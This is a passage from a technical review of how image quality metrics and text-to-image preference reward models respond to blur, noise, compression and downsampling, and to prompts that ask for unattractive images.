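Damage too slight to see complicates the measurement. The ARNIQA blur at level 1 is an extreme case that barely alters the image. Visibility also depends on viewing conditions. The eye is most sensitive to patterns of about four cycles per degree of visual angle, and a pattern covers a smaller angle as the viewer steps back. A blur that spoils an image on a large monitor may be invisible on a phone. Below the threshold of visibility, perceived quality does not change, so a small reversal in the score does not conflict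 with human judgement.

*Banana100* (2026) tests metrics on images copied repeatedly with Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, where each copy adds a little damage. People couldn't reliably judge the damage from a single step, so the study compared images 4, 9 or 19 steps apart, where the decline is obvious to the naked eye. Even then, none of the 21 no-reference metrics passed completely, which is a more serious failure than misranking two copies that look identical.

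A stronger contrast setting can make an image look better. Many photographs are a little flat, so a moderate increase in contrast improves them, while a large increase wipes out detail in the highlights and shadows. Among the seven equal-error copies of one photograph shown by Duanmu and colleagues, the contrast-stretched one scores 1.115 on VIF, a full-reference metric on which an exact copy scores 1, so VIF rates it above the original. Turning a photograph slightly does little harm to it, but the rotated copy has an SSIM of 0.427, well below the JPEG copy's 0.740, because SSIM penalises it for differing from the original. For changes like these, the setting measures how far the image has moved from the original, and quality may rise or fall as the setting increases.

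The third objection concerns images that already have a fault. One pattern can make another less visible, an effect called contrast masking, which is strongest when the two share location, orientation and level of detail. Adding a little grain to a heavily compressed image could therefore hide some of its block edges and make it look better, despite the extra noise. This is an inference from how masking works, and a rating study would have to confirm it for real images. The effect of adding mild blur to a grainy image is less speculative. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, and averaging $n$ independent noise values with equal weights divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt n$. The blur therefore removes grain along with detail, and some viewers will prefer the result. Becker and colleagues also warn that the order of combined degradations changes the outcome, and recommend always reporting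 it.

A narrower premise still holds despite these objections. If two copies of an undamaged image are given different levels of only one degradation (blur, noise, JPEG compression or downsampling), the more heavily damaged copy should not look better. This assumes that viewers can see the difference between the levels and that the image is not supposed to look blurred or grainy, which some prompts request.

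SSIM orders severity almost perfectly within each image, with an L value of 0.9992 on the Waterloo database. On LIVE, a smaller database with human ratings, *dipIQ* reports Spearman correlations between SSIM and the ratings of 0.970 for noise, 0.974 for JPEG and 0.952 for blur. This close agreement is indirect evidence that people's ratings also fall with severity, since it would otherwise be hard to explain. However, the correlations pool images over a wide range of damage, so they provide little evidence about neighbouring mild levels.

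Under the narrower premise, a reversal between two levels that viewers can't tell apart counts as a tie. Scorer B's two-point rise at level 1 is a failure only if people can see that the level 1 copy is worse than the original.

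## How quality metrics respond to blur, noise and compression

Learned metrics usually detect strong blur, but they respond less reliably to noise and JPEG compression. Most of the direct evidence comes from three recent experiments, which score quite different things.

In the first test, Tiwari and colleagues applied six degradations at four levels, as part of their work on pictures reconstructed from EEG, a recording of electrical activity on the scalp. Every metric compares a damaged copy with its original. CLIP-L/14, a large version of CLIP, and SigLIP, a similar image-and-caption network, each turn the two images into vectors, and the score is the similarity between those vectors. The table gives the Spearman correlation between score and severity, with the sign set so that higher is better.

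| Degradation | CLIP-L/14 (64 images) | SigLIP (64 images) | SSIM (1,085 images) | Squared error (1,085 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.934 | 0.915 | 0.720 | 0.738 |
| Noise | 0.823 | 0.890 | 0.914 | 0.968 |
| JPEG | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.717 | 0.612 |
| Downsampling | 0.948 | 0.927 | 0.844 | 0.779 |
| Faded colour | 0.890 | 0.877 | 0.579 | 0.625 |
| Shift | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.233 | 0.605 |

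Tiwari and colleagues used ImageReward, LPIPS and DISTS only in a separate test of whether a reconstruction keeps the meaning of the original picture, so this test's figures are not evidence about preference reward models.

The highest possible value in the table is probably 0.968, not 1. If the calculation pools all the images, many copies share a severity level while their scores differ, and the two rankings can't match completely. With $g$ equally large levels, a metric that separates the levels perfectly gets

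$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{g^2}}$$

which is 0.968 for four levels. Squared error gets exactly this figure for noise, which is strong evidence that the correlations are indeed pooled, so a low entry need not mean that a metric puts one image's copies in the wrong order.

Liao and colleagues compared five metrics because they needed one to define severity for OD-CLIP, a version of CLIP that they trained to recognise the type and strength of damage. LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ-FR compare an image with its original, while CLIP-IQA and MANIQA need no original. The researchers plotted each metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, against the strength of blur, noise, JPEG compression and downsampling, and only LPIPS rose smoothly for all four types of damage.

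*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applied 12 kinds of damage at five severity levels to ten short clips of driving video. A baseline network, PerceptionHealthNet, predicts a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1 from the frames alone. The correct value is based on the severity setting rather than human ratings. For 6 of the 12 kinds of damage, the average prediction never rose from one severity level to the next. The published "monotonicity fraction" of 0.475 would correspond to 57 monotonic combinations of clip and damage type out of 120, although Aher doesn't explain the calculation.

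### Blur

For blur, CLIP-L/14 (0.934) and SigLIP (0.915) come close to the ceiling, while squared error reaches only 0.738. The networks' similarity scores also seem to vary less between photographs than squared error does, though the sample of 64 images is small.

Liao and colleagues measured LPIPS at 41 blur widths from 0 to 4 pixels. The distance from the original, averaged over many training images, rose at every step, from 0 to 0.658, though it could still fall at some steps for individual photographs. CLIP-IQA rose quickly under light blur and then flattened. It separates sharp images from blurred ones but hardly separates heavy blur from heavier blur, so it would change little if a deblurring program only partly removed heavy blur.

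Results for one kind of blur may not carry over to another. In *DRIVE-C*, the Spearman correlation between predicted and correct values was 0.80 for motion blur, which smears the image along a line, and 0.13 for defocus blur, which spreads each point in every direction. Between levels 1 and 5, the average prediction fell from 0.229 to 0.041 under motion blur, but only from 0.380 to 0.325 under defocus. Clean clips also averaged 0.380, so the mildest defocus did not change the average.

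### Noise

In the EEG study, noise reverses the order of the metrics. Squared error reaches the ceiling, SigLIP gets 0.890 and CLIP-L/14 gets 0.823. In the OD-CLIP tests, LPIPS again orders all 41 noise levels correctly. Its average distance at the strongest setting is 0.735, its largest response to any of the four degradations. Liao and colleagues describe irregularities in the other four metrics only for blur, JPEG compression or downsampling.

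Scorers that work without an original have more trouble. PerceptionHealthNet rated noisy video as healthier than clean video, with an average prediction of 0.380 for clean clips, 0.388 at noise level 1, 0.522 at level 3 and 0.457 at level 5. The clips are stored with H.264 compression, which can remove some fine grain, but that would explain a flat response, not a rise.

*Banana100* contains a more extreme case. BRISQUE, where lower is better, gave one clean image 34.1. After an image generator had copied the picture 20 times, it was full of visible noise, yet its score had improved to −9.8. That change of about 44 points is about as large as the spread among the study's clean starting images, from −3.2 to 41.1, so BRISQUE is very sensitive to this damage but scores it as an improvement. *Banana100* examined 23 no-reference metrics, and only two consistently detected the decline. However,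 the generator's noise isn't plain Gaussian noise, and it can come with other faults such as a greenish tint.

*Partial-Reference IQA Based on Hermite-Gauss Structural Prediction and Texture Deviation* (2026) lists two measures of how well each metric agrees with human ratings for each type of damage. On one database, MUSIQ gets 0.89 and 0.90 for blur but 0.77 and 0.76 for noise. CLIP-IQA also agrees less well on noise, with 0.70 and 0.69, compared with 0.85 on both measures for blur. Some entries for other metrics and degradations are identical on a second database, which looks like a copying error, so the exact values deserve little weight.

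### JPEG compression and downsampling

Of the four common degradations, JPEG compression has the lowest correlation for every metric in the EEG table. The JPEG correlation is 0.734 for CLIP-L/14, 0.717 for SSIM, 0.701 for SigLIP and 0.612 for squared error.

LPIPS put all 66 JPEG quality factors from 95 to 30 in the right order, but its average distance rose only from 0.008 to 0.130, about a sixth of its range for noise. TOPIQ-FR and MANIQA reversed markedly under JPEG, so at some settings a more heavily compressed set of images got the better average score. The rescaling makes it hard to judge how serious these reversals are, because if a metric barely responds to compression, stretching its curve to run from 0 to 1 also magnifies small fluctuations. *DRIVE-C* has an unscaled example of a weak response, with average predictions of 0.372, 0.386 and 0.333 at JPEG levels 1, 3 and 5.

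Downsampling is easier for CLIP-L/14, at 0.948, but several other metrics respond to it inconsistently. DISTS reversed at the strongest settings, TOPIQ-FR and MANIQA were irregular, and CLIP-IQA responded unevenly. Even LPIPS fell to a Spearman correlation of 0.9987 across 61 scale factors, compared with 1.0000 for the other three degradations. That small gap is equivalent to about two dozen swaps between neighbouring scale factors.

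A metric can respond weakly to compression because it was designed to detect something else. *MSIQ* (2026) proposes a super-resolution metric that targets distorted geometry and responds about 71 times as strongly to geometric damage as to JPEG. In the same study, LPIPS and DISTS tracked increasing geometric damage more consistently than the specialised metric. But they also respond to many other kinds of visual change, so a high LPIPS distance alone doesn't identify the fault.

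### Metrics built on vision-language models

CLIP-IQA compares an image's CLIP vector with the vectors for two phrases, such as "a good photo" and "a bad photo". If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two similarities, the score is

$$Q=\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference between the similarities affects the result. The score flattens as it nears 0 or 1, which could contribute to the early flattening under blur.

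*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness, which is that images with very different human ratings can have nearly the same similarity to the two phrases. CLIP's image vector tends to get shorter as quality falls, but the similarity calculation scales every vector to the same length, which removes this information. The team restored it by adding a second score based on the sizes of the vector's entries, adjusted because length also depends on the subject of the picture. The two scores complement each other because phrase similarity works better among good images and vector length works better among badly damaged ones.

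The correction helped only a little on artificially damaged images, raising the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.681 to 0.737 on CSIQ, from 0.579 to 0.599 on TID2013 and from 0.501 to 0.525 on KADID-10k. Most of the mismatch between CLIP-IQA's scores and human ratings on these databases must have some other cause.

Text prompts are also a poor way to get severity estimates from CLIP. In the OD-CLIP experiments, plain CLIP's estimates had a Spearman correlation of −0.137 with the correct values, no better than chance. DA-CLIP, which was trained to recognise types of damage, got −0.010, and OD-CLIP got 0.888. A separate test suggests that the problem is in CLIP's text encoder. Liao and colleagues compared prompts naming different blur widths with a prompt naming a width of 1.0, and the prompt for 0.1 was closer to it than the prompt for 0.9.

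CLIP-L/14's 0.934 for blur is consistent with this, because the EEG study compared two image vectors, and the distance between them grew with the blur. CLIP's image vectors therefore do change with blur, but matching them against text picks up little of that change.

Newer metrics use larger models. *Uncertainty-Guided Adverse Weather Restoration via Gated Transformer Network* (2026) describes Q-Align as predicting one of five verbal levels, from "bad" to "excellent". DeQA-Score predicts a distribution of ratings to reflect the uncertainty in human opinions. Training on five coarse labels does not require a model to separate two copies of an image that both count as "good". A score that averages the levels, weighted by their predicted probabilities, could still fall slightly with mild blur.

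Neither Tiwari et al. nor Liao et al. include Q-Align, DeQA or MUSIQ in their severity tests. The restoration paper calls Q-Align highly robust to unfamiliar damage when introducing the metric, but gives no severity curve to support this. *NightIQA* (2026) is more cautious about such metrics, noting that they were developed and tested almost entirely on daytime images and that their behaviour under the combined faults of night photographs is largely unexamined.

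Multiple-choice tests give indirect evidence about what the underlying models can perceive. *DistortBench* (Goyal, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models on 13,500 four-choice questions about the type and severity of image damage. The best model answered 61.9% correctly, which is about as accurate as the average person (60.2%) but less accurate than a majority vote of people (65.7%). Larger models were not reliably better, and most models did worse when they reasoned at length before answering.

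A second image for comparison may help more with noise than with blur. On satellite images in *SenseBench* (2026), the model Qwen3VL-32B improved from 0.689 to 0.792 on noise questions when it received a pair of images instead of one, but only from 0.718 to 0.727 on blur questions. These tests measure whether a model can identify damage, which may not match how the damage affects a quality score.

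### Shrinking the image

Many image networks accept only a small fixed input, often 224 by 224 pixels. Reducing a 1024-pixel image to that size divides every length by 4.57, so a blur 2 pixels wide shrinks to about 0.44 pixels.

The loss of evidence is larger than those widths suggest. Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of a repeating pattern by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

where $f$ is the number of repeats per pixel. Take a pattern that repeats every four pixels. At full size, a blur of width 2 leaves 0.7% of its contrast. In the small image, where the width is 0.44, a pattern that repeats every four pixels keeps 79%. The fine patterns that the blur destroyed don't fit in the small image anyway, whether or not anyone blurred the original.

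Resizing a 1024-pixel image to 224 pixels also weakens other degradations. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, it divides the standard deviation of independent noise by about 4.57, which reduces strong noise from 20 to 4.4. An 8-pixel JPEG block becomes 1.75 pixels wide, too small for its edges to show clearly. An image that was shrunk by a factor of 4 and enlarged again still has the detail of a 256-pixel image, which is more than the network's 224-pixel input can hold.

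Shrinking the image can therefore explain a weak response to mild damage in any metric with a small input. It might also explain the contrast between the two blurs in *DRIVE-C*, because a long motion streak survives shrinking better than a small defocus spot. This is a guess, since it depends on the size at which the baseline processes its frames. Shrinking is a poor explanation for the low JPEG correlations in the EEG study, because squared error, which doesn't need a small input, has a lower correlation than CLIP-L/14.

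MUSIQ partly avoids the problem by including patches from the full-size image. The texture metric *TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still has the problem, because it resizes every image to 256 by 256 pixels before scoring it.

### Averaging over the image

A network that cuts a 224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gets 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Suppose each patch has its own quality score and the final score is their average. If damage lowers $m$ of $N$ patches by $\Delta$ points, the average falls by

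$$\frac{m\,\Delta}{N}$$

When a score is the average of 196 patches, a 50-point drop in four of them lowers it by only 200/196, or about 1 point. If ordinary images differ by 10 points, nobody could spot the fault from the score. *From Glance to Scrutiny* (2026) argues more generally that a single quality score contains little evidence about the location, type or severity of damage.

TRIG provides a partial remedy by also producing a map of 64 by 64 cells, in which low values mark unrealistic texture. When Xu, Cui and colleagues blurred parts of real photographs, the map's values fell in the blurred regions and stayed much the same elsewhere. The map can still be averaged into a single score. For one photograph with a naturally out-of-focus background, the average fell from 0.967 to 0.462 after the team added uniform blur to the background. The drop was large because the background covers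 much of the picture. The same fault in 2% of the cells would lower the average by only about 0.01, although it would still show on the map.

These examples resemble TRIG's training data, which included uniform blur inside selected regions. They show that the map can locate this kind of damage, but not that it would find every kind.

Averaging hides local damage, but it doesn't explain why a metric would miss blur or noise that covers the whole frame. In *DRIVE-C*, the baseline's predictions fell steadily from 0.341 at level 1 to 0.167 at level 5 when droplets or dirt covered part of the lens, but hardly moved under defocus, which affects the whole picture. This is the opposite of what averaging would produce. Averaging matters a little for ordinary blur, because smooth areas such as sky barely change. A photograph that is half sky will show a smaller average drop than one full of leaves,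 and such differences lower a pooled correlation. Real networks can weight patches unequally, as MUSIQ's classification token allows, so the calculation for a plain average applies to them only roughly.

### Features trained to recognise objects

An object-recognition network has to give a sharp photo of a dog and a blurred one the same label. A feature that changes a lot between the two photos doesn't help with this task and can cause mistakes, so training favours features that stay the same. This is also true, to a lesser extent, of networks that match images with captions, because few captions mention slight blur or compression.

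Xu, Cui and colleagues removed fine detail from images and measured how much each network's features changed. Features from recognition and captioning networks changed little, while those from TRIG's own network changed most. TRIG's network started as the discriminator of a texture generator, the part that learns to tell real textures from generated ones.

They also blurred 50,000 real photographs and 50,000 images from each of 12 generators. FID, a standard distance between two sets of images, uses features from the Inception recognition network. Mild blur barely affected it, but under heavy blur it scored the real photographs as less realistic than the generated images. TRIG's distances for the different sets converged as blur destroyed the images' texture, as expected of a texture metric.

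LPIPS seems to contradict this account, because it also relies on recognition networks yet had the best curves in the OD-CLIP comparison. It probably did well for two reasons. First, LPIPS takes features from several depths, and the early layers of a recognition network still respond to edges and fine texture. TRIG also keeps the early layers of its network and discards the two deepest blocks. Second, LPIPS subtracts the features of the original image, which largely cancels out the subject of the picture and leaves even a small effect of the damage measurable. A no-reference metric has no original to subtract, so it must detect the same small effect among much larger differences between subjects, and insensitive features harm it more.

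The EEG study is consistent with this interpretation. CLIP's vectors come from the end of the network, where one would expect the most invariance, but they track blur well when the original image is available for comparison.

The choice of training images also matters. TRIG's distance has a Spearman correlation of −0.747 with human ratings of realism on the RAISE collection, where a more negative value is better. The correlation was +0.349 when Xu, Cui and colleagues started from a discriminator trained on ImageNet photographs, and −0.577 when they started from random weights. A discriminator isn't rewarded for naming objects, so recognition training alone can't explain this result. General-purpose features can still be useful. Gram-MMD, Napolitano and Nguyen's texture metric, reached −0.743 with features from an image-compression network and −0.688 with features from DINOv2, a general vision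 network.

### Reversals that remain unexplained

Shrinking, averaging and invariance all weaken a metric's response to damage, but they don't explain a large response in the wrong direction, such as BRISQUE's 44-point improvement or the higher health predictions for noisy video. The scorer may be responding to noise as it would to real texture, since both add fine detail. TRIG offers some indirect support. When Xu, Cui and colleagues left noise out of the training examples of damage, the metric's correlation with people's ranking of image sources went from −0.750 to +0.300. That ranking concerned generated images rather than added noise, but the result suggests that a scorer may need examples to learn that noise is a fault.

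The JPEG reversals are harder to interpret. Block edges add sharp lines to an image, and a metric that gives sharper images higher scores might raise its score for them. That could explain the reversal in MANIQA, which takes only the compressed copy as input, but TOPIQ-FR also reverses even though it compares the copy with the original. Access to the original evidently does not guarantee correct ordering, since DISTS also uses it and reverses under heavy downsampling. Small reversals could still result from a weak response, because an incidental change in the image can then affect the score more than the damage does. Curves on each metric's original scale, with results for individual images, would show whether MANIQA and TOPIQ-FR really score some compressed images higher or merely fluctuate around a nearly constant score.

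## How preference reward models score degraded images

Preference reward models learn from choices between generated images and usually take the prompt into account, so their scores may depend less on image damage than those of quality metrics do. Blurring a photograph raises the score that some reward models give it.

### What the training pairs teach about blur and noise

When one image in a training pair is slightly softer than the other, the preference usually depends on something else, such as whether the picture shows the right number of people. The model may then learn to score blur based on what tends to accompany it in the data. It could learn to penalize blur because weak generators probably make soft images along with other mistakes, or to reward it because attractive portraits often have blurred backgrounds.

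Filtering can also remove examples of mild faults from the training data. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that HPSv3 was trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. If that figure is the share of people who chose the winner, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a score gap of at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points. A barely visible difference in sharpness would not produce such agreement, so the filter would remove such pairs.

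Some developers train their reward models to ignore noise. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. To make the model robust to low-level properties, its developers vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and add Gaussian noise to every pixel. If they keep the recorded vote the same, as is usual with this technique, the model learns to rank a pair in the same order with or without the noise. This may help it predict votes, but it should also make the model less sensitive to noise that a generator produces.

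The prompt complicates matters further. As a rough simplification, the score of an image $x$ for a prompt $c$ has two parts:

$$r(x,c)=F(x,c)+Q(x)$$

Here $F$ stands for how well the image fits the prompt and $Q$ for its general appearance, though a trained network may not separate them cleanly. Blurring an image changes $F$ little if the prompt doesn't mention blur and the subject stays recognisable, so most of the change in the score must come from $Q$. If the prompt asks for a blurred picture, $F$ rises with the blur while $Q$ may fall, so the total can rise or fall.

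### Blurring photographs of faces

Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested how three preference reward models and LAION-Aesthetics, a scorer that rates appearance without a prompt, respond to blur. The study was mainly about skin tone, and blur served as a control. Xu made seven versions of each of 210 photographs of real faces. One was the original, three had Gaussian blur of increasing width (up to 3 pixels), and three were downsampled by increasing amounts and then enlarged. The reward models always received the neutral prompt "a photo".

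Xu's summary figure measures how much the score falls on the two sides of the original. The first column of the table below reverses its sign, so a positive number means the softened copies scored higher. Because the scorers use different units, the second column gives Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo's lead over the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 for comparison, based on average scores from *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

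| Scorer | Change with blur | Lead of the newer generator | Change relative to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.436 | 0.671 | −65% |
| ImageReward | −0.162 | 0.767 | −21% |
| PickScore | +0.354 | 1.345 | +26% |
| HPSv2 | +0.013 | 0.010 | over +100% |

ImageReward gave the blurred copies lower scores, while PickScore and HPSv2 gave them higher ones. HPSv2's scores rose by 0.013 and PickScore's by 0.354, but HPSv2's scores lie much closer together, and its gain from blur exceeds the gap between the two generators. This comparison assumes that both teams ran the scorers on the same scale, which the size of the numbers suggests.

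Small differences in HPSv2 scores can also affect which image a user keeps. On generated faces, both of Xu's summary measures for changes in skin lightness were below 0.003 for HPSv2, but using HPSv2 to choose the best of four images shifted the selected skin tone by 14 degrees on a standard scale of skin lightness. That is about half a step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale.

A reward model's response to one kind of damage is a poor guide to its response to another. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred images, from a blur width of about 2 pixels, but it lowered its scores by 0.088 when Xu changed the lightness of the skin, by 0.108 when he changed the lightness of everything else, and by 0.095 when he rotated the colours. ImageReward did the opposite for blur and rotated colours, lowering its scores for blur and raising them slightly, by 0.040, for rotated colours.

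Xu calls PickScore's response to blur a mild sign of reward hacking. Nothing was optimising the score in this test, but the result suggests a way that a generator could exploit it. The result comes only from photographs of faces, all scored with the same prompt, and may not carry over to generated images. In the same study, LAION-Aesthetics strongly favoured darker skin on generated faces (an asymmetry of −0.211) but showed a weak effect in the opposite direction on photographs (+0.032).

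No comparable published test of reward models appears to use graded noise or JPEG compression, and none appears to cover HPSv3 or UnifiedReward (another reward model built on a vision-language model) for any degradation. For these cases, the evidence comes from image pairs or restoration studies.

### Pairs of clean and damaged images

In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs with a clean image and a damaged one. For some pairs, they blurred generated images that fitted their prompts, simulating an out-of-focus camera or rapid movement. For others, they had an image-editing model redraw a region such as a hand or a face, which produced structural faults. The published averages combine both kinds of damage.

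When a scorer clearly separated the two images, HPSv2.1 scored the clean one higher in 93.5% of cases, PickScore in 89.6%, ImageReward in 81.8% and plain CLIP in 68.4%. If near-equal scores count as errors, PickScore ranks first at 83.8%, followed by HPSv2.1 at 67.3% and ImageReward at 63.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that HPSv2.1's judgements are noisier, because its accuracy drops quickly as the required margin grows. Its narrow scale may partly explain this, if the same margin applied to every scorer.

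These results are hard to reconcile with PickScore generally scoring blurred images higher, unless the blurred pairs were a small part of the test. The images and prompts may explain the difference. The blurred pairs used generated images with prompts that described them, from the collection that supplied PickScore's training data. Blur that hides an object named in such a prompt makes the image fit the prompt less well, whereas a blurred face still fits the prompt "a photo". The blurring operations also differed.

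*LL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image restoration, lists the Spearman correlation between scorers and human judgements for each restoration task.

| Task | HPSv3 | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing compression artefacts | 0.784 | 0.192 | 0.792 |
| Removing defocus blur | 0.612 | −0.015 | 0.621 |
| Removing noise | −0.133 | −0.333 | 0.712 |
| Removing rain | −0.449 | −0.604 | 0.452 |

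HPSv3 nearly matches LPIPS on compression and blur, but fails on noise. On pairs of denoised images, it agreed with people only 44% of the time, and ImageReward only 37%. These results don't prove that either model scores noisy images higher. A person may mark down a restored image because it no longer shows the original scene, but a reward model that never receives the original can't make that comparison. An attractive image with invented detail could therefore get a high score from the model and a low one from people. Even so, HPSv3's good result on blur can't be used as evidence about noise.

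### Prompts that ask for unattractive images

A reward model is wrong to penalise degradation that the user asked for. Guo and colleagues built a test around such requests. They took 300 captions of ordinary scenes from the COCO collection and 12 aspects of appearance, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion, from the dataset behind VisionReward, another reward model. For each caption, they picked two to four aspects at random and looked up how VisionReward's labelling guidelines describe a bad result on each. A large language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then rewrote the caption to request those effects.

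Ten image generators produced two pictures for each caption, one from the original prompt and one from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL-235B judged which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better, and the team dropped ties. Its ratings agreed closely with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each reward model then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and was counted as correct if it gave the better-fitting picture the higher score.

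| Model | Trained on human preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | no | 0.965 |
| CLIP-L | no | 0.913 |
| GPT-5-Chat | general assistant | 0.853 |
| PickScore | yes | 0.851 |
| HPS | yes | 0.835 |
| ImageReward | yes | 0.762 |
| MPS | yes | 0.706 |
| HPSv2.1 | yes | 0.565 |
| HPSv3 | yes | 0.381 |

HPSv3 scored below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so it gave the higher score to the wrong picture in more than half of the pairs. The published figures also imply that the picture with the requested effect was the right answer in about nine out of ten pairs. Each model's accuracy is therefore close to how often it picked that picture, and always picking it would have been about as accurate as CLIP.

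In one example, the prompt called for a poorly lit image full of noise. HPSv3 gave the noisy picture 0.17 and the conventional one 11.56. Since the scores differ by more than 11 points, the model probably detected the noise and bad lighting but lowered the score for them even though the prompt requested them.

Two comparisons separate these abilities. Let $x_o$ be the conventional picture, $x_a$ the one with the requested effect, and $p_o$ and $p_a$ the two prompts. For either prompt, the lead of the conventional picture is

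$$D(p)=r(x_o,p)-r(x_a,p)$$

If $D(p_o)$ is positive, the scorer rates the damaged or unattractive picture lower when nobody asked for it. If $D(p_a)$ is smaller than $D(p_o)$, the request has some effect on the score. The scorer is correct only if $D(p_a)$ is negative, which means the better fit to the request outweighs the loss in general appearance.

HPSv3 easily passes the first test. Its average $D(p_o)$ was positive for all ten generators, from 1.1 points for a generator trained on preference scores to 9.4 for Nano Banana. It mostly fails the last test, which PickScore usually passes. PickScore's result is weak evidence that it can detect blur, because a scorer that doesn't respond to blur could get the same answer from the wording of the prompt alone. A scorer that rates blurred images higher, as PickScore did on Xu's faces, would be especially likely to pass when the prompt asks for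 blur. Blur and noise account for only part of the 12 aspects, so the accuracies in the table don't measure accuracy on degradations alone.

A second experiment suggests that HPSv3 gives too little weight to prompts much more widely. Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and used Nano Banana to make them sad, angry or fearful, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures were 55%, 49% and 77% for ImageReward, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP, which has no preference training. The edits should not have added blur or noise, so the failure probably has more to do with a learned preference for pleasant images.

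### A learned taste or a lost skill?

Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to preference training. They argue that the complicated prompts are not too hard for networks of this kind, because BLIP and CLIP can match them to the right pictures. Their best evidence is that BLIP-L reaches 0.965, while ImageReward, which starts from BLIP, reaches only 0.762. BLIP's success is only indirect evidence about whether HPSv3 can handle the prompts, because HPSv3 builds on Qwen2-VL.

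*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* proposes instead that preference training erodes a model's visual reasoning. If so, a reward model may score a conventional picture higher because it can no longer work out which picture fits the prompt. But lost understanding alone should push accuracy towards 0.5, and HPSv3's accuracy is well below that. A bias towards conventional images must therefore be part of the explanation for HPSv3, though weaker understanding could give that bias more influence over its scores. For ImageReward and PickScore, the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

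Generators trained on preference scores show the same tendency. DanceFlux was trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, the pictures it made from the rewritten prompts fitted those prompts no better than the conventional pictures did. DanceFlux and Playground 2.5, another generator tuned for appearance, succeeded significantly less often than their base models. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore had no significant drop in success (p = 0.57), but its pictures for the rewritten prompts scored 10.7 on HPSv3, compared with 6.5 for the base model. It seems to have produced the requested effects in a milder, more polished form.

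### Real photographs with deliberate faults

Guo and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on photographs from AVA, a collection taken from photography websites, with labels such as motion blur and image grain. They argue that faults in these photographs can look deliberate. A language model led a search that gathered about 6,270 candidates. A second model rejected those that were not really unconventional and wrote two captions for each of the others, one that included the style and one that described only the content. After filtering, 2,928 photographs remained.

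The generator Z-Image Turbo made each "clean" image in this test from scratch, using the caption that described only the content. HPSv3 then scored the original photograph and the generated image against the caption that included the style. The generated image scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that usually runs from about 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 for "analog degradation", a category for the faults of old film and similar media.

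The 13.2-point difference can't be read as the penalty for grain or scratches, because the two images also differ in composition, subject details and whether a camera or a generator produced them. HPSv3 may score generated images higher. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on it, below most modern image generators, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. Training on real photographs as examples of high quality should reduce such a bias, but may not remove it.

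If Z-Image Turbo also made copies of ordinary, undamaged photographs from AVA, the average gap for those pairs would show how much the generator's style raises the HPSv3 score. Subtracting it from 13.2 would give a better estimate of the penalty for degradation. A cleaner test would add grain to a single image and score both versions with and without a request for grain. The current experiment shows that HPSv3 often scores a polished image above a photograph that has the requested style, but not how much of the difference comes from the degradation.

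### Should there be one standard of quality?

There is a reasonable case for scoring all images by a common standard. Most people who type a short prompt want a sharp, well-lit picture, even if they don't ask for one. Blur and noise are usually accidents, and a scorer that didn't penalize them whenever a prompt mentioned mood or atmosphere would be of little use for catching faults. Guo and colleagues accept that average preferences exist and that the reward models do what they were built to do.

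They object to applying that standard when the user has asked for something else. They say clarity is the only one of their 12 aspects that could count as a technical flaw, and photographers sometimes use low clarity to convey movement or emotion. They also argue that an image generator is a creative tool, so it should follow explicit instructions that most people wouldn't give. They worry that if a system keeps returning polished pictures, users will learn to want what it produces, which they call "reversed alignment".

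They also question whose taste the average represents. About 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and each had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time. The 95% confidence filter then removed the pairs on which people disagreed, the same pairs where unconventional tastes would show up.

They also note that Nano Banana and GPT-Image make both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures well, so handling unusual requests better doesn't have to lower the quality of conventional pictures.

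I find the objection convincing for explicit requests, but it doesn't justify dropping the penalty for damage when the prompt doesn't mention it. The two positions mostly concern different prompts. In the earlier formula, a scorer can keep a strict $Q$ as long as $F$ can outweigh it when someone asks for blur. Restoration involves no such requests, so a common standard is much easier to defend there.

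### The penalty on rich detail

Reward models may also score images lower for having too much detail. Ba and colleagues had a language model add details of style, lighting and texture to 800 prompts. Six generators then made images from both the basic and the refined prompts. The table shows the average scores for four of the generators, with the basic-prompt images first.

| Generator | ImageReward | PickScore | LAION-Aesthetics |
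|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 20.689 → 20.395 | 5.884 → 6.169 |
| SDXL | 0.719 → 0.687 | 21.853 → 21.789 | 6.446 → 6.857 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 0.955 → 0.914 | 22.034 → 22.012 | 6.555 → 6.780 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.982 → 0.967 | 22.021 → 21.899 | 6.642 → 6.846 |

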